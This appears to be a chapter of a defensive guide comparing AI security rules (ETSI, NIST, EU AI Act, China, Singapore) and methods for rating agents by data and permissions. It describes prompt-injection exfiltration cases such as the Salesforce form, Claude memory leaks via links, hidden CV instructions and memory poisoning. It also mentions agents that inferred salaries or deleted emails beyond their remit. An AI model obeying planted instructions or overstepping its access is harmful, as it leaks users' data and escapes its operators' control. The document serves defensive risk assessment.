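A small firm can read the five controls in Cyber Essentials and know roughly what it has to do. Most AI security texts take more work. They mix duties with advice, address several kinds of organisation at once, and sometimes depend on other documents that nobody has finished writing. Five questions help to establish what a text requires:

- Whom does it bind: the company that built the model, the company that runs it, or someone else?
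- What triggers the duty? It might be selling a system, using one for a certain purpose or signing a government contract.
- Who chooses the control, the rule-writer or the organisation?
- What proof would satisfy an inspector or a customer?
- Is compliance mandatory?

Readers can answer four of these questions from the wording of the sample 180-day logging rule in the first section. The rule applies to the retailer that runs the email assistant, and running the assistant triggers it. The regulator has chosen the control, and the log is the proof of compliance. But whether the retailer has to comply depends on the document the rule appears in. It would be law in a statute, a contract term in a purchase order and a suggestion in a voluntary code.

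### ETSI EN 304 223

The UK code of practice that DSIT took to ETSI became a European standard on 8 December 2025, when ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), usually called EN 304 223. Its definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code". National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The deadline applied to those bodies, and companies can still ignore the standard unless a law, a contract or a customer requires it.

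Its 13 principles follow the life of an AI system:

- Secure design (principles 1 to 4) covers staff training, designing for security, analysing threats and keeping humans responsible.
- Secure development (5 to 9) covers the protection of assets, infrastructure and the supply chain, then documentation and testing.
- Secure deployment (10) covers what end-users need to know.
- Secure maintenance (11 and 12) covers updates and monitoring.
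- Secure end of life (13) covers the disposal of data and models.

Most duties fall on three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, System Operators deploy and maintain one, and Data Custodians control the permissions and integrity of the data that a model or system uses. One company can belong to all three. The retailer is a System Operator because it runs the email assistant, and it would also become a Developer if it trained the model further on its own correspondence. Academics who build systems only for research and don't plan to deploy them are outside the intended audience.

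Each principle except the tenth opens with a line on whom it "primarily" concerns, but the provisions are a better guide to who must comply. The line for principle 5 lists only the three groups above, but one of the principle's provisions requires end-users, who include ordinary consumers, to protect sensitive data. That requirement seems hard to enforce against consumers.

#### "Shall" and "should"

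Under ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement that an organisation has to meet to claim conformance. "Should" marks a recommendation, which it can conform without following. ETSI does not allow "must" in its standards except in direct citations. Of the 72 numbered provisions in EN 304 223, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only "should".

The difference matters most where related provisions use different verbs. System Operators *shall* log system and user actions, but they only *should* analyse the logs for anomalies and breaches. Developers *shall* test what they release as part of a security assessment, but they only *should* use independent testers. A company could therefore conform even if its own staff ran the tests and nobody read the logs, and unread logs would not have exposed the breaches that EFF described.

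Overlapping provisions sometimes use verbs of different strength. Developers "shall" create an audit trail that includes the management of prompts (provision 5.1.2-3), but they "should" keep a log of changes to system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour (provision 5.2.4-3). A cautious Developer would keep the log, since the stricter provision arguably requires it.

The examples in the standard are optional. A Developer that lets outside customers query its model through an API must apply controls against attacks made through it. The standard gives query rate limits as an example, but the Developer could choose a different control.

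#### Three kinds of rule in one standard

Provision 5.2.4-1.2 is prescriptive. It requires Developers to release cryptographic hashes, but only for model components they make available to others. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing the file even slightly produces a different string. The recipient calculates the hash of the file they received and compares it with the one the Developer released. A match shows that the file is the one the Developer hashed, provided the recipient got the released hash from a source an attacker doesn't control. It does not show that the file is safe, because a model poisoned before it was hashed would also match.

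Provision 5.1.2-2 is outcome-based. It requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that their systems withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure, but it specifies no attacks, test or acceptable failure rate. Taken literally, the requirement is impossible to meet for a language model that reads email from strangers, and a later provision states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. The sensible reading is that a system should withstand attacks as far as its risk assessment justifies, which makes the provision close to a management-based rule.

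Provision 5.1.3-1.3 is clearly management-based. System Operators must apply controls to the risks they have identified, taking into account factors that include cost and "their corporate risk tolerance". The retailer from the previous section could therefore reject a worthwhile safeguard because customers bear most of the losses it would prevent. The retailer may consider those losses, but the provision does not require it to.

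Some provisions combine the types. One allows an AI system permissions on other systems only where its function requires them, and requires somebody to assess the risk of each permission. An inspector could object if the retailer's assistant had the power to change prices, which it does not need for answering email. The inspector would have a weaker case against an unlimited refund power, because the retailer decides what the assistant is for and could include refunds.

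For training data from public sources, Developers *shall* document where the data came from and how they obtained it, and *should* record at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection. The date helps with the domain-buying attack that NIST described. If a domain changed hands in March, a Developer can rule out that attack with a record showing that it copied the pages in January, but not with the address alone.

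Most evidence of compliance with EN 304 223 is documentation, such as risk assessments, asset inventories, incident plans and test results. The standard sets no numerical thresholds, so two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same system passes. The discussion of auditing below covers ETSI's separate specification for assessing conformity.

### NIST's unfinished guidance

NIST is adapting two of its cybersecurity publications to AI, and both projects have changed their names. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". NIST didn't update its older documents, so readers will find both sets of names. The new wording doesn't limit the work to unusually powerful systems. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, written before the change, includes credit underwriting and CV screening among its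 examples.

The first project is NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Cyber AI Profile. It follows the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary catalogue of outcomes such as protecting stored data against disclosure and tampering. A profile applies these outcomes to a concern that many organisations share, and NIST has written others for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. The AI profile has three focus areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and stopping attackers who use AI. A company that wants only to protect its own chatbot would start with the first.

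NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026, and held three working sessions in April and May. It had planned to release a fuller public draft during 2026, but in November the renamed project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and offered only the preliminary draft.

The second project comes closer to naming controls. NIST's SP 800-53 is the catalogue from which the low, moderate and high baselines come. An overlay adapts those controls to a particular technology by selecting some, modifying others, adding guidance and filling in values that the catalogue leaves blank. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, called COSAiS until 20 October 2026 and COSIS since, proposes overlays for five uses:

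- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a large language model;
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which estimates outcomes from past data;
- using a single AI agent;
- using several AI agents that work together;
- developing AI systems, where the overlay would connect the catalogue to NIST's existing guidance on secure development and the misuse of powerful models.

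None of the five had reached a full public draft when NIST updated the project page in October. The page listed a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. The outline, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), proposes one report on the general method and another on predictive systems. NIST had hoped to publish a first draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025.

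The retailer would want the overlay for a single agent, which has no outline yet. The retailer can still use the ordinary SP 800-53 controls for the accounts, servers and payment software around the model. The overlays will be optional, since NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions" as suit them. However, a government contract could make an overlay binding.

### The US defence framework

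In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the US Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI systems that the department acquires, and then to require contractors to follow it. The provision became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence authorisation act.

The framework must cover threats such as insiders, data poisoning, tampering and the theft of AI systems. Protection must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do to national security or foreign policy. Contractors would have to protect the most capable systems to a level similar to that of national security systems, a category that includes classified military networks. Congress also told the Secretary to tailor the requirements narrowly to the work each contractor does and to weigh the security benefits against how much the requirements would slow AI development.

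The section currently imposes duties on the Secretary. Contractors acquire duties when the department amends its procurement rules or takes similar action. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *CMMC for AI?*, Congress set no deadline for either the framework or the contractor requirements. The only fixed date was 16 June 2026, when the department had to give congressional committees a progress update. The section doesn't require anyone to publish that update, so contractors may not see it.

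The suspension of part of a defence certification scheme has also made the timetable less predictable. Congress wanted the framework to extend existing schemes where feasible, and it named the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), whose costs worried ACT's members. The second phase of CMMC, which would have made certification by outside assessors much more common, was due to begin on 10 November 2026. In August, the department suspended it while a task force considered reforms, as SecurityInfoWatch reported in *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that officials were still working through contractors' comments in September. The department could write the AI framework first, but it might then have to rewrite the parts that depend on CMMC.

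Section 1512 of the same act covers the department's own practices. It required an AI security policy within 180 days and a review by 31 August 2026. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an August opinion article in the Washington Examiner, notes that the review had to identify gaps in current practice and consider commercial tools for protecting AI systems while they run. The review's findings could influence what contractors eventually have to do, but section 1512 does not itself specify which controls contractors must install.

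### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, will impose the broadest binding duty of the texts covered here. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must also have protections against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

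The duty falls on the provider, broadly the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Whether the duty applies depends on the system's purpose. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the provider of a CV-screening tool would have to deal with David C's example of a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV. The retailer's email assistant may be just as easy to attack, but it probably falls outside Article 15 because handling orders and refunds is not on the list.

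The Act names types of attack but leaves the provider to choose "appropriate" defences. Nearby articles are more specific. For example, companies that use high-risk systems must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. Providers show that they comply with Article 15 through technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which they can carry out themselves for most of the listed uses. Providers that break their obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms.

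#### When the duty applies

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. One stated reason for the delay is that technical standards were late.

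The rules are more lenient for older systems. A recruitment tool that goes on the market in June 2027 will be exempt from the high-risk rules unless its provider significantly changes the design on or after 2 December. Cooley, a law firm, says a provider can also keep selling new units of an existing model if the design stays materially the same. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding products they have already sold, but it could discourage them from redesigning old systems to make them more secure.

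Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, but probably only if they were on the market before the rules applied, because the date appears in a paragraph about those systems. A new system sold to a ministry in 2028 would probably not get the extra time, although Cooley presents the date as an extended deadline for public-sector systems in general.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate cybersecurity duty under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. A company that trains such a model and also sells a recruitment tool could therefore already have to protect the model, while its duty for the tool is still a year away.

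#### The standard behind Article 15

The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that explain how to comply. *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), or prEN 18282, is their draft standard for Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Under the draft, a provider would first describe the system's circumstances, then identify vulnerabilities, threats and risks, select measures, test them and document the results. For each main type of attack, the draft sets out measures under five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. It also has sections on acceptance criteria and on what testers should assume the attacker knows.

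Much of the draft standard prEN 18282 is management-based. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft says that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk, and it leaves conventional security, such as protecting the servers, to other standards. A provider that followed only this draft would miss ordinary software flaws like the one in OpenClaw.

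The draft went out for comment in May 2026. DIN, the German standards body, accepted comments until 15 July, according to its notice for *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). Publication is planned for 12 January 2027, less than 11 months before Article 15 starts to apply. Even after publication, a provider that follows the standard will be presumed compliant only once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

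CEN and CENELEC have also shortened the procedure for AI standards. If national members approve a draft at the comment stage, the two bodies can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. CEN and CENELEC (2025) describe this step as exceptional and temporary. Providers would get a standard sooner, but its first edition could contain problems that reviewers had already pointed out.

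ETSI's EN 304 223 is available now and covers many of the same topics, so a provider could reasonably use it to prepare. However, conforming to it may not satisfy Article 15.

### China's numerical thresholds

Unlike the European texts, China's standard for generative AI sets numerical thresholds for acceptable performance. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to companies that offer generative AI services to the public, mainly services capable of shaping public opinion or mobilising people.

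The "T" in the standard's number means that it is recommended. But according to its text, the standard supports the registration of AI services, and the AI compliance website Tech Jack Solutions points out that a recommended standard becomes compulsory in practice when regulators rely on it. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, questions how enforceable the stricter measures are in such a competitive industry.

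The main text contains two central thresholds. A company may not use a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", and at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs have to be acceptable. The other figures come from an appendix marked "for reference", which describes how an assessor could check compliance:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample or size | Passing result |
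|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data for each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model outputs | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software, from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
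| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

The last two rows complement each other, because a model that refused everything would pass the first refusal test but fail the second. The appendix is also less strict than the main text, which requires a model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, with no allowance for error.

Samples of this size give fairly reliable estimates. If an assessor draws 1,000 questions at random, a model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 88% has only about a 3% chance of reaching the 90% threshold, while one with a true rate of 92% has about a 99% chance. The refusal test is less precise because it uses fewer questions. A model whose true refusal rate is 93% on questions it should refuse would still have about a 10% chance of passing.

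But these estimates describe performance on the question bank, which may not resemble what users or attackers ask. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it. It does not clearly require companies to keep those questions out of the final assessment, so a model could score well partly because it was improved using the same questions.

The 90% threshold also applies to 31 categories of risk combined, so a model can pass despite serious failures in some of them. If an assessor spread 1,000 questions evenly, each category would get about 32, and a model could fail every question in three categories and still pass. The appendix sets a minimum number of questions in the bank for each category but no minimum score.

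The thresholds mostly measure things other than security, which is their largest limitation as security rules. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and CSET's translation usually uses "safety" because the standard is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems. The 31 categories include incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, copyright infringement and unreliable answers. Unless the test questions included the attack, a model could score 100% and still send a customer's address to a stranger who had hidden an instruction in an email.

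The data checks are similarly weak evidence against poisoning. If an attacker places 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, a random sample of 4,000 has about a 1% chance of containing even one, and a reviewer looking for illegal content might see nothing wrong with that document. The 96% threshold helps find widespread bad material, but poisoning may require only a small amount.

The standard does have security requirements in the narrower sense. Companies have to separate the training environment from the one that serves users, inspect models regularly for backdoors and monitor inputs for injection attacks. The standard sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements. For services used in critical infrastructure, medicine or finance, companies have to choose protection appropriate to the risk and the setting, much as they do in Europe. The standard is the most prescriptive text covered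 here, but it becomes management-based roughly where security is hardest to measure.

### Singapore's guidelines for financial firms

Financial regulators have another option, because they supervise the same firms year after year. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. The consultation closed on 31 January 2026, so firms should check for a final version before relying on the details below.

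Under the proposal, a firm would identify where it uses AI, keep an inventory and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Controls in areas such as data, testing, human oversight, cybersecurity and outside suppliers would then be proportionate to the rating. A bank might need only basic rules for a tool that summarises internal meetings, but it would need much stronger testing and monitoring for a tool that approves loans, even if both used the same underlying model. MAS would also adjust its expectations to the firm's size and the nature of its business.

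MAS guidelines are not law, and departing from them is not an offence, but banks have good reason to follow them because MAS can take a departure into account when it assesses a firm's overall risk. A bank has to persuade a supervisor that it has followed them, and the supervisor can ask for the inventory, question a low rating and compare it with the ratings other banks gave to similar tools. Having someone outside the firm who can challenge its judgement partly addresses the weakness of "corporate risk tolerance" in EN 304 223, but it depends on the supervisor having the skill that Coglianese and Lazer thought management-based rules require. European banks may be in a similar position, because the AI Act generally leaves the supervision of financial institutions to their existing regulators.

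### The texts compared

| Text | Whom it binds | Trigger | Who chooses the control | Proof | Force and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI, EN 304 223 | Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians | Building or running an AI system for deployment | Mostly the organisation | Documents, tests, published hashes | Voluntary; final |
| NIST, Cyber AI Profile | Nobody directly | A decision to use it | The organisation | None fixed | Voluntary; preliminary draft |
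| NIST, COSIS overlays | Nobody directly | A decision to use them | NIST proposes, the organisation adjusts | Assessment of the chosen controls | Voluntary; concept paper and one outline |
| US Congress, section 1513 | The Secretary of Defense, then contractors | A defence contract involving AI | The Pentagon, according to risk | Not yet settled | Law in force; no deadline for the framework |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Selling such a system or putting it into service in the EU | The provider | Technical documentation and conformity assessment | Mandatory from December 2027 or August 2028; supporting standard in draft |
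| Standardization Administration of China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Providers of public generative AI services | Offering such a service | Mixed, with numerical thresholds for content | Sample tests and records | Recommended, but supports registration; in effect |
| MAS guidelines | Financial institutions in Singapore | Using AI | The institution, in proportion to risk | Inventory, risk ratings, test records | Supervisory guidance; proposed in November 2025 |

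## Classifying an AI system by its role, data and permissions

NIST's baselines depend on how much harm a system's failure could do. Under MAS's proposed guidelines, banks would rate each use of AI partly by its impact. An organisation therefore has to classify a system before choosing its safeguards. It records what the system does, what data it can reach and what actions it can take, and rates the system on that basis.

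### Building the inventory

OWASP's *General controls*, part of a free guide to AI security from a non-profit foundation, describes an inventory of current and planned AI uses as the bare minimum first step. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. List every AI system in use, including those bought from suppliers or built into other products. The retailer would list its email assistant, but also the summary button that its helpdesk software gained in an update.
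2. Name an owner who answers for the rating and can have the system switched off. For the email assistant, this could be the head of customer service.
3. Record the business process that the system supports and what would happen if it failed or gave wrong answers.
4. Record all the data it can read, whether or not it normally needs it.
5. Record every action it can take, including loading web pages and saving notes for later.
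6. Record who can put content in front of it. For the email assistant, that is anyone who can send an email.

OWASP suggests surveying staff to find the systems. A survey will miss features that staff don't think of as AI, so it helps to compare the answers with purchase records and the list of outside apps that can access company accounts.

The business process matters because technically identical systems can differ in importance. In *AI Native Asset Intelligence*, Engelberg, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) at Sola Security compare a database of live customer transactions with an identical one that developers use for testing; losing the first would do far more damage.

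The inventory should list every action the AI system's account permits, including any that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. If the retailer's assistant can change prices as well as issue refunds, its entry has to include price changes.

The sixth step is easy to get wrong because outsiders' text often arrives through internal systems. The software developer Simon Willison describes a 2025 example in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, a collection of blog posts about attacks on AI agents. Researchers typed instructions into a public Salesforce form for prospective customers. The text stayed in the customer database until an employee asked Salesforce's AI agent about it. The agent then put prospective customers' email addresses into an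 image's URL, and loading the image sent those addresses to the researchers' server. An assessor who considered only where the text was stored would have recorded it as internal.

### Impact levels and the highest-rating rule

US federal agencies rate their systems under FIPS 199, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). Other organisations may also use it. An assessor lists the types of information in a system and, for each type, rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could do.

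| Level | Overall effect | Effect on the organisation's work | Harm to individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Main functions continue, noticeably less effectively | Minor |
| Moderate | Serious | Main functions continue, significantly less effectively | Significant, but not life-threatening |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | One or more main functions stop | Death or life-threatening injury |

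Any one of these effects can justify a level. Financial loss also counts, but NIST uses words such as "minor" and "major" instead of amounts. An organisation should set its own amounts before anyone starts rating, since a £200,000 loss could be minor for a national chain and ruinous for a small shop. Raters assume that the breach has happened, so they don't lower a system's rating because an attack seems unlikely.

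The highest-rating rule, which NIST calls the "high water mark", applies twice, first to combine the ratings for different types of information. In one of NIST's examples, a purchasing system holds sensitive contract information, rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability, and routine administrative information, rated low for all three. The system takes the higher rating in each category, so it is rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability.

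*Selecting security control baselines*, a copy of NIST's guidance, explains that a second standard, FIPS 200, then applies the rule across the three ratings to select a baseline. The purchasing system is therefore moderate overall.

### What a single level hides

The rule is simple and cautious, but the resulting level doesn't show which ratings produced it. Of the 27 possible combinations of three ratings with three values each, one comes out as low, seven as moderate and 19 as high. A public flood-warning page that must stay online could be high only for availability, while a database of police informants could be high for all three. Both would get the same label, although the flood-warning page mainly needs spare servers and the database mainly needs secrecy.

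Organisations should therefore keep the three ratings next to the overall level. Those that want finer distinctions can also rank systems within a level. This ranking is an optional part of *RA-2 Security Categorization* in NIST's control catalogue.

A different simplification in FIPS 199 causes more trouble for AI agents. The standard rates information. NIST acknowledges in a footnote that running programs also need protection and could have their own ratings, but for simplicity it assumes that the worst-case rating of the information covers them. An agent that reads only public product pages will look harmless if the assessor rates only what it reads, even if it can also place orders with suppliers.

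An assessor can largely fix this within FIPS 199 by also rating the records that the agent can change, such as the order ledger. The standard also allows managers to raise a rating. In its power plant example, they raise confidentiality from low to moderate because disclosure of the system's own information or processing functions would do more harm than the data ratings reflect.

Kressel, Perrella and colleagues wrote *SAFE-AI* (2025) for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. *SAFE-AI* adapts NIST's risk process to AI and leaves the categorisation step largely unchanged. That step seems adequate for a model that sorts documents, but an agent also needs a check on what it can change.

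### Everything the system can reach

Many AI systems use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds matching passages to the model's input. OWASP counts those documents among the assets an organisation has to protect. An assistant that usually quotes the holiday policy may be searching the whole shared drive. The rating should reflect the most sensitive document a search could return, because someone may eventually ask for it.

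The data an AI system can access includes its stored memory. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul got personal details out of Claude, which can remember past conversations. Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on pages it had already opened. Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and instructions telling Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links. The sequence of page requests revealed the name, and the attack also extracted the user's home city and employer. An assessor who had looked only at the web pages Claude was reading would have rated the data as public. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has opened.

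Sensitive data can also end up in the model itself. Kressel and colleagues advise treating a model as sensitive if it changes after exposure to sensitive information, because attackers might extract that information. If the model does not change, it retains none of the information, though logs and saved notes may still contain copies.

#### When permitted documents combine

In Anthropic's comment, the agent worked out employees' salaries using only documents it was allowed to read. For example, a budget might put the total salaries of a three-person team at £150,000, while offer letters in shared storage show that two members earn £45,000 and £50,000. The third must then earn £55,000, although no document contains that figure.

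A combination of data may be more sensitive than any of its parts, but the highest-rating rule cannot capture this because it takes the maximum of the separate ratings. NIST recognises this problem for personal data in its draft *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), which defines personally identifiable information to include data that identifies someone only when combined with other information.

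Nobody can check every combination of documents, since 10,000 documents form about 50 million pairs and the salary example needed three documents. It is easier to start from the secrets, much as FDD recommends starting from unacceptable outcomes when designing an agent. The owner lists the facts that would do serious damage if they got out, such as salaries or a planned merger, and looks for documents that would jointly reveal them. If the system can access such a set of documents, its confidentiality rating should match that of the secret.

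Employees with the same access could always have done the salary calculation, but most would never have tried. An agent might do it while handling an ordinary request.

### Permission-based tests for agents

Impact ratings describe how bad a failure could be. Two simpler tests identify dangerous combinations of an agent's permissions, on the assumption that some prompt injections will succeed.

#### The lethal trifecta

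Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that can read private data, takes in text from untrusted sources and can send information to the outside world. An agent with only two of these is acceptable under this test, because the theft requires all three.

External communication covers much more than email. Any web request can carry stolen data in its address, including a request to load an image or open a link the user clicks. Users can also create the combination unintentionally when they connect tools from different suppliers. Willison gives the example of GitHub's connector for AI agents, which had all three properties by itself. It could read public bug reports that anyone could file, read private code and publish changes.

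The trifecta is a test for data theft, so it misses other harms. If the retailer's assistant could read email and issue refunds but had no access to private data, it would pass the test, but a stranger could still use it to take money.

#### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers harmful actions as well as theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

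- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally. Changing state means altering something, such as a file, a customer record or an account balance.

An agent that needs all three should not act unless a person approves its actions or the developer provides another reliable check.

Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant with A and B searches the web and knows the user's details, but asks for confirmation before booking. A research agent with A and C browses freely in a sandbox that contains none of the user's accounts. An internal coding agent with B and C changes live systems, but reads only material from trusted authors. An agent can also switch pairs during a session, for example by browsing the web and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal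 files.

The retailer's email assistant has all three properties, so under this rule it should not issue refunds unsupervised.

#### Where the Rule of Two misclassifies

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the rule but objected that an agent with A and C can do harm even without private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk", and Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher there, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B cannot change anything that matters to its user's security. This answers the objection if assessors interpret "sensitive" broadly. But a hurried assessor might decide that an agent that reads the web and posts from a company's public social media account lacks B, because it handles no private data.

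An agent with A and B can also cause harm through the people who rely on it. Suppose a CV-screening tool reads applicants' files (A) and holds personal data (B), but can only make recommendations to a recruiter. It satisfies the Rule of Two, yet hidden text in an applicant's file could still win that applicant an interview. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome, but this is true only if nobody bases an important decision on it.

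An agent with B and C can do damage without an attacker. The email-deleting agent in Anthropic's comment could have made the same mistake in a mailbox containing only trusted messages. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

Memory creates another gap, because the rule applies to a single session. Anthropic warns that an attacker can plant misleading text that an agent saves and acts on long after any scan of the original input. An agent could read a hostile web page on Monday with A and C, save a note, and act on the note on Tuesday with B and C. Both sessions would appear to comply. Meta does not specify whether "change state" includes changes to the agent's own memory. A cautious assessor would distrust any note the agent wrote during a session with untrusted content.

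The exception for human approval may also be too generous. In August 2026, Willison reported on a test that Anthropic had published, in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their usual permission prompts. Only 13.6% refused it. The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own systems, and Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative to human approval. Even so, an approval button alone does not justify treating an agent as if it lacked C.

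The trifecta and the Rule of Two both count properties without measuring how serious each one is. An agent that can refund £5 and one that can pay out £5 million both have property C. The tests help identify designs that need closer attention, but an organisation still needs the impact rating to decide how much protection each design warrants.

### One model in three deployments

Suppose the retailer uses the same model for a public question-answering page, an internal tool that summarises supplier contracts, and an agent that reads customers' emails and updates their records. Reasonable ratings might be:

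| Deployment | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Overall level | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public question page | Low | Low | Low | Low | Incomplete: no private data | A and C |
| Contract summariser | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Incomplete: no external communication | A and B |
| Customer-record agent | Moderate | High | Moderate | High | Complete | A, B and C |

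The public page answers from published help pages. A wrong answer about returns might cost the retailer a few refunds, and customers can read the original pages if the tool is down. Nothing the tool reads is secret, but FIPS 199 sets a minimum impact rating of low for every system because the system's own workings need some protection. The page's replies go to strangers, so they count as external communication. If the retailer connected the page to its order database, the page would also have access to private data, which would complete the trifecta.

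Public information can still warrant a moderate or high rating. In NIST's example, an organisation rates the public information on its web server as moderate for integrity and availability. A page on what to do after swallowing poison could be rated high for integrity, because wrong advice might kill someone.

The summariser gets the same ratings as the contract information in NIST's purchasing example. Suppliers write much of the contract text, so the retailer should treat it as untrusted. The tool can only display text to staff, but if its window also loaded web images, malicious text in a contract could cause prices to be sent to a competitor through them. OWASP points out that the EU AI Act does not cover risks to company secrets, so a tool like this can need serious protection without being high-risk under the Act.

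The third deployment can edit or delete any of the retailer's 400,000 customer records. A leak of names and addresses would be serious. If the agent corrupted all the records, the retailer could not deliver its orders. Integrity is rated high because delivery is a main function. Staff could answer emails by hand for a few days, so availability is rated moderate.

If the database software let the agent change only the record of the customer whose email it was handling, one hostile message could no longer damage every record, and a moderate rating for integrity might be defensible. The retailer would have lowered the level by changing a permission, without changing the model.

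### How classifications go wrong

The worst failure is to leave a system unrated. Staff have a reason to hide an AI tool if reporting it means losing it. An organisation will probably find more of these tools if it lets people register them without penalty and keep using the harmless ones while it rates the rest.

Copying a supplier's rating is another common shortcut. FedRAMP's *Understanding Baselines and Impact Levels* (2017), from the programme that authorises cloud services for US agencies, tells suppliers to rate their services by the types of information they process, store and transmit. That rating doesn't account for how a particular customer uses the service. If the retailer ran its customer-record agent on a service authorised for moderate-impact information, the agent would still be a high-impact system, and the service might not protect it well enough. The owner should rate the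 use first, then check whether the service is adequate.

Two companies could also use the same product and get different results from the trifecta test because their settings differ. For example, OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which Willison welcomed in June 2026, restricts outgoing web requests that could carry stolen data.

Some owners deliberately under-rate systems because a lower level usually means fewer controls and an earlier launch. They may describe ordinary use instead of the worst plausible case, or divide a system into parts that look harmless separately, such as one agent that reads email and another that edits records on the first agent's instructions. Connected agents should get a joint rating, since a hostile email can affect both. It also helps to make the owner write down the worst outcome the system could cause, and to have someone outside the project compare the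 rating with those of similar systems.

A correct rating can also become wrong when someone adds a tool. Willison noted in 2025 that the note-taking product Notion let users connect its AI agent to services such as Gmail and GitHub, and that those users were unlikely to understand the danger. *RA-2 Security Categorization* calls for organisations to revisit ratings throughout a system's life. If the only review is each January, a connection added in February would go unrated for 11 months. The owner should therefore rate the system again whenever someone adds a tool, data source or group of users, or switches on memory. Since remotely hosted tools can change after approval, the owner should base the rating on everything the tool's access would allow.

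## Ranking threats by how easily they can be exploited

To decide which threats to its customer-record agent to deal with first, the retailer's security team needs to judge exploitability as well as impact. Exploitability is how easily a given attacker can turn a weakness into a successful attack on a given system. An impact level doesn't include how likely a breach is, so the agent is high-impact whether the danger comes from a hostile email, a stolen password or a compromised add-on.

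### Four methods for ordinary software

Security teams have long had to rank flaws in ordinary software. They usually refer to a flaw by its CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies it in a public list of known flaws.

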